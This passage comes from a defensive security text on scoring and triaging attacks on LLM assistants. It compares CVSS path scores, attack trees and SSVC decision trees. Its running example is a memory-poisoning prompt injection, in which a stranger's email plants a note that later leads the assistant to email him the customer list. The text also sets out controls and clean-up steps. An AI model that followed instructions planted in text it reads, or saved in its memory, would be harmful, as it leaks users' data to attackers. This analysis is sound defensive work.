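Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that CVSS barely distinguishes between isolated attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that it distinguishes better when an analyst looks at whole systems, because paths that combine several attacks differ in more of the ways CVSS measures. Their own baseline scores don't support this, since 13 of their 15 paths score 7.5 and the other two score 6.5 and 5.9.

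They attribute the clustering to choosing network attacks that need no privileges and goals with one High loss each. These settings cap the score at 7.5, since a single High loss contributes 3.60 and the easiest possible attack contributes 3.89. The combining rules can't add variety either, because they only pick the highest or lowest of the existing numbers.

The 1-to-5 ratings in the companion study separated the routes to the same goal better:

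| Route to interfering with medical care | Likelihood (1–5) | CVSS path score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 7.5 |
| Poorly managed model sessions | 3–4 | 7.5 |
| Errors in the orchestrator, including memory poisoning | 2–3 | 7.5 |
| Tampering with the model | 2–3 | 7.5 |
| Interception of the web connection | 3 | 5.9 |

Tampering with the model got a lower likelihood rating than prompt injection because it usually requires access to the model's files or training data. The CVSS scores don't reflect this difference in likelihood.

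Nagaraja and Bahsi's better reply is that the absolute score matters less than where the difficulty lies in each tree and how much adding a defence changes the score. They describe the numbers as mainly a tool for ranking and comparison.

### What defences do to the score

A defence changes one or more of a step's CVSS values. Multi-factor login raises the privileges an attacker needs, for example, and human approval changes User Interaction from None to Required. Each defence also has a cost level from 1 to 4, covering engineering, infrastructure, operation and inconvenience to users. These are the results for prompt injection:

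| Defences | Path score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to approved devices | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up prompts and separate data from instructions | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five preconditions and require human approval | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Human approval does not lower the score further in the last row, because the hardened preconditions already cap the path at the same value. Nagaraja and Bahsi count this as a strength, since it helps a team avoid redundant controls. They still recommend approval for high-impact medical actions. Under their rules, combining approval with the prompt defences would also give a score of 5.3, without hardening the preconditions.

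Orchestrator errors are the attack path that includes memory poisoning. Execution controls alone, including a list of permitted tasks and integrity checks on context passed between components, lowered this path's score to 5.3. Hardening every precondition lowered it to the same score.

The reduced score of 5.3 for prompt injection is too low for indirect attacks, such as the stranger's email. The tree requires the attacker to compromise the user's prompt channel before any injection, including one through an outside knowledge base. But an attacker who can edit an article in that knowledge base doesn't need a doctor's login. If indirect injection had its own branch, hardening the five preconditions would leave that branch, and therefore the whole tree, at 7.5.

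Logging, alerts and key rotation don't change the path score. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude them because they limit the damage after an attack but don't make any attack harder. Excluding them is consistent, but a team that chose its defences by score alone would never adopt these measures.

### What the numbers can't mean

CVSS values are ordinal, like AIVSS scores, so a value of 1.9 doesn't mean a step is half as likely to succeed as one with 3.8. The AND rule also ignores path length. Ten steps with a value of 2.22 give the same result as two, although an attacker who must complete ten uncertain steps will usually fail.

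Replacing the values with measured success rates solves only part of the problem. Suppose the stranger's email gets a note saved in 20 per cent of tests. In separate tests, the team writes a note into memory by hand, and the model follows it half the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 10 per cent, but this is valid only if the steps are independent, and they may not be, because the same model performs both. The wordings that get saved may also be the ones the model follows most often, in which case the true rate could be close to 20 per cent. If only vague notes get saved and the model ignores vague notes, the rate could be close to zero.

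The team can avoid this by measuring the second rate only in runs where the first step succeeded. Multiplying the two rates is then correct even if the steps aren't independent. Running the whole attack many times and counting the thefts is simpler still.

A path score can still help a team compare versions of the same system scored under the same rules. It shows which step limits a route and whether a control leaves another route open. It doesn't measure how likely a theft is, and a path that scores 5.3 in one tree isn't necessarily safer than one that scores 5.9 in another.

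### A small tree for the office assistant

The stranger can get the customer list through memory, or by having the assistant send the list as soon as it reads his email. To keep this tree simple, we assume the company has already stopped data from leaving through web requests.

```
GOAL: the stranger gets the customer list (OR)

  Through memory (all, in order)
    1. His email enters the context window
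    2. The model saves the instruction
    3. A later session loads the note
    4. The model emails him the list

  At once (all, in order)
    1. His email enters the context window
    4. The model emails him the list
```

Every step has an Attack Vector of Network and needs no privileges. Steps 1 and 3 depend on a request from the employee, so User Interaction is Required and the value is 2.84. Steps 2 and 4 depend on the model obeying, which it does only sometimes, so Attack Complexity is High and the value is 2.22. The lowest value on each route is 2.22, so with Nagaraja and Bahsi's settings and a High loss of confidentiality, both routes score 5.9.

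Scoring the same attack as a single flaw with those settings gives 5.3. A single vector includes both the employee's request and the model's unreliability, and each lowers the score. In the tree, they belong to different steps, and the AND rule counts only the worse one. Splitting an attack into steps can therefore raise its score without making the attack easier, so a team shouldn't compare path scores with ordinary CVSS scores.

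The tree is more useful for comparing controls:

| Control | Through memory | At once | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Employee approves each memory write | 5.3 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Employee approves each outgoing email | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Notes expire after 14 days | 5.3 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Approval adds User Interaction to step 2 or step 4. Expiry raises the Attack Complexity of step 3, because the monthly report now has to fall within 14 days of the email. Only approval of outgoing mail lowers the score of the whole tree, because it is the only control that affects both routes. If web requests could still carry data out, the tree's score would stay at 5.9 even with that approval.

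The employee also has better information when she approves outgoing mail than when she approves saved notes. When the assistant asks to save a note about the auditors, nothing has happened yet and the note sounds plausible. When it asks to send 4,000 customer records to an unfamiliar address, she can see what is wrong. She will stop reading these requests if she has to approve every routine reply, so the assistant should ask only when customer data is going to a new outside address.

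Her refusal leaves the note in memory, though, and the same request will come back next month. Making notes expire limits this repetition. In the running example, the report comes three weeks after the email, so the note would already have expired. Even a better-timed email could affect only one monthly report. The path score doesn't reflect this benefit, because it is the same for one theft as for twelve. Expiry also has few drawbacks, provided that employees can keep the notes they have confirmed and that using a note doesn't extend its life.

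The company should start with approval of outgoing mail and add expiry. Approval of memory writes is worth having for notes the assistant derives from outside text, but would be a poor choice as the only control.

### SSVC: from a score to a decision

A path score doesn't determine when to act. SSVC, a method from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses decision trees meant to settle the timing. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* lists four outcomes: Defer (do nothing for now), Scheduled (fix it during normal work), Out-of-cycle (fix it sooner, with extra resources if necessary) and Immediate.

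A company that runs the affected software answers four questions: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, how useful the flaw is to an attacker, and how much an attack would harm people or the organisation. According to *Enumerating Action Priority*, a page of SSVC documentation, the outcome for a flaw under active attack is never Defer. Without evidence of exploitation, the outcome is Defer or Scheduled unless the harm would be very high.

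CISA has its own tree, with the outcomes Track, Track*, Attend and Act in rising order of urgency. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Attend means fixing it sooner and involving managers. trivialsec's *TypeScript implementation of SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization)*, a free software library, reproduces the whole tree, so the team can apply it to the stranger's email:

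- **Exploitation:** none, a public demonstration or active attacks. Similar attacks are public, but nobody has reported one on this assistant, so either of the first two values is defensible.
- **Automatable:** yes, as for the CVSS metric of the same name.
- **Technical impact:** partial, because he controls one note and the actions that follow from it, not the whole assistant.
- **Harm to the mission and to people:** medium or high, depending on what the customer list contains.

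| Evidence of attacks | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a demonstration only | Track | Attend |
| Active attacks | Attend | Act |

For most companies, losing the full customer list every month would be high harm, so the outcome is Attend. Choosing between "none" and "demonstration" is difficult but doesn't change the outcome here, which depends on how much harm the theft would do and whether it has already happened.

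SSVC ranks the stranger's email above the employee's flaw, which reverses the CVSS order:

| Finding | CVSS 4.0 | Automatable | Technical impact | Harm | SSVC outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory server needs no password | 9.3 | Yes | Total | High | Attend |
| Employee reads customers outside her region | 7.1 | No | Partial | Low | Track |
| Stranger's email plants an instruction | 7.0 | Yes | Partial | High | Attend |

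The memory server counts as high harm because anyone who can write to it can plant the same note. SSVC doesn't rank the two Attend findings, and a team with enough staff should work on both.

CISA designed its tree for its own work, and its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* refers organisations with different missions to other trees. CERT/CC says teams can also change the outcomes to suit how much risk they accept, as long as they document the change and apply it consistently. For an assistant with memory, a sensible change would be to raise the outcome by one level if the damage can continue after a patch.

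CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive to US federal agencies, bases repair deadlines on four questions: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. These questions need care when a system takes in outside text. An assistant on an internal server could count as unexposed even though anyone can email it. A flaw in an in-house assistant that has no CVE number couldn't appear in the catalogue even if attackers were exploiting it.

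### An SSVC tree for AI

*AI/LLM Triage* (2025) is a version of SSVC for AI systems, with branches for memory manipulation and tool misuse. It asks whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, who is responding (the deployer, the application's developer or the user), and what type of attack it is. These are some of the outcomes for an application's developer, with the priority in brackets:

| Attack type | No known exploit | Demonstration | Active attacks |
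|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Monitor (low) | Sanitise prompts (medium) | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) |
| Tool misuse | Sanitise prompts (medium) | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) | Retrain the model (high) |
| Memory manipulation | Monitor (low) | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) | Retrain the model (high) |

The stranger's email fits all three rows. During an active attack, it would have medium priority as prompt injection but high priority as memory manipulation, so its priority depends on how the team classifies it. No question covers the harm, so a note that changes the date format would rank the same as one that leaks the customer list.

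The tree's recommended actions are worse, because they include retraining the model but not inspecting memory or restricting a tool. Retraining wouldn't remove the stranger's note, which is stored outside the model, and a company that rents its model can't retrain it anyway.

The tree also has little authority. It comes from the trivialsec library, whose download page, *ssvc*, lists one collaborator, chrisdlangton. The official SSVC software, CERT/CC's *CERTCC SSVC*, is a separate package. The trivialsec library lists NIST's general page on AI risk management as the tree's official source, but that link doesn't show that NIST wrote or approved the tree.

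The tree is labelled version 1.0 but reads like a draft. The library's introduction describes different outcomes from the tree's, and different questions, which cover access to the model, poisoned data and the effect on the system. Until someone resolves these contradictions and tests the tree, a team should use CISA's or CERT/CC's instead.

### Putting the methods together

For the office assistant, the work could go in this order:

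1. Search memory and the outgoing mail for signs that someone has already used the flaw. If the team finds a planted note that has sent out the list, the SSVC outcome rises from Attend to Act.
2. Draw the tree for the worst goal and find a control that affects every route. Put a temporary version in place the same day, such as blocking customer data from leaving by email.
3. Give each separate flaw a CVSS score and vector, so that suppliers and other teams can understand it. Keep the AIVSS factors as notes on the agent.
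4. Set the deadline with SSVC. Use CVSS to order findings with the same outcome only if their scores differ by a lot.
5. Make the permanent fix, then run the whole attack again across several sessions, with ordinary notes in memory.
6. Record the clean-up as a separate task with its own owner, and keep the finding open until both tasks are complete.

The last step differs from standard SSVC. *Enumerating Action Priority* treats the analysis of a deployed system as finished once the organisation has applied a full fix. Under that rule, a memory-poisoning finding would be closed while the assistant was still following the stranger's note, because a fix can leave planted entries in place, as Ruflo's update did.

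### Cleaning up after memory poisoning

CISA's directive requires agencies, in some cases, to check whether an attacker had compromised a system before they patched it (CISA, 2026). A similar check for an assistant with memory has to cover the stored text as well as the software.

The team should stop the assistant from reading or writing memory, then copy the memory store and logs before deleting anything. Otherwise, the team may lose the only record of which email introduced the note and when.

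**Inspecting the stored memories.** The team should first check the entries that the assistant saved after reading outside text, going back to when the flaw first existed. If entries don't record their source, the team has to review everything from that period. Searching for email addresses and words such as "always" will find crude instructions, but a false fact may contain neither. The employee should read her own notes, because she is most likely to know that no auditor ever asked for the list.

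**The team should remove the poisoned entries and their copies.** Copies may be in summaries or saved procedures, for example, so the team should check everything the assistant wrote while a poisoned entry was in the context window. It also has to clear search indexes, caches and old versions, and mark affected backups so that nobody restores them. If it can't separate good notes from bad, it's safer to start with an empty memory and let the employee add back what she needs.

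**Rotating tool credentials.** The stranger never saw the database password because the connector logged in on his behalf. The team should still replace any password, key or access token that was in the context window, memory or files the assistant could read, and cancel the old ones. It should do this after fixing the flaw and removing the bad notes, or the assistant might leak the new credentials too. If an attacker is already using a stolen key, the company has to cancel it at once and may need to replace it again later.

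**Testing before reopening memory.** The team can request the monthly customer report in a new session, using invented customer records and redirecting outgoing mail to a test mailbox. It should repeat the request many times, since a surviving note may take effect only occasionally. The sent-mail log will show which customer lists were already sent outside the company. Deleting the note can't recover that data, so the company will have to deal with those losses separately.
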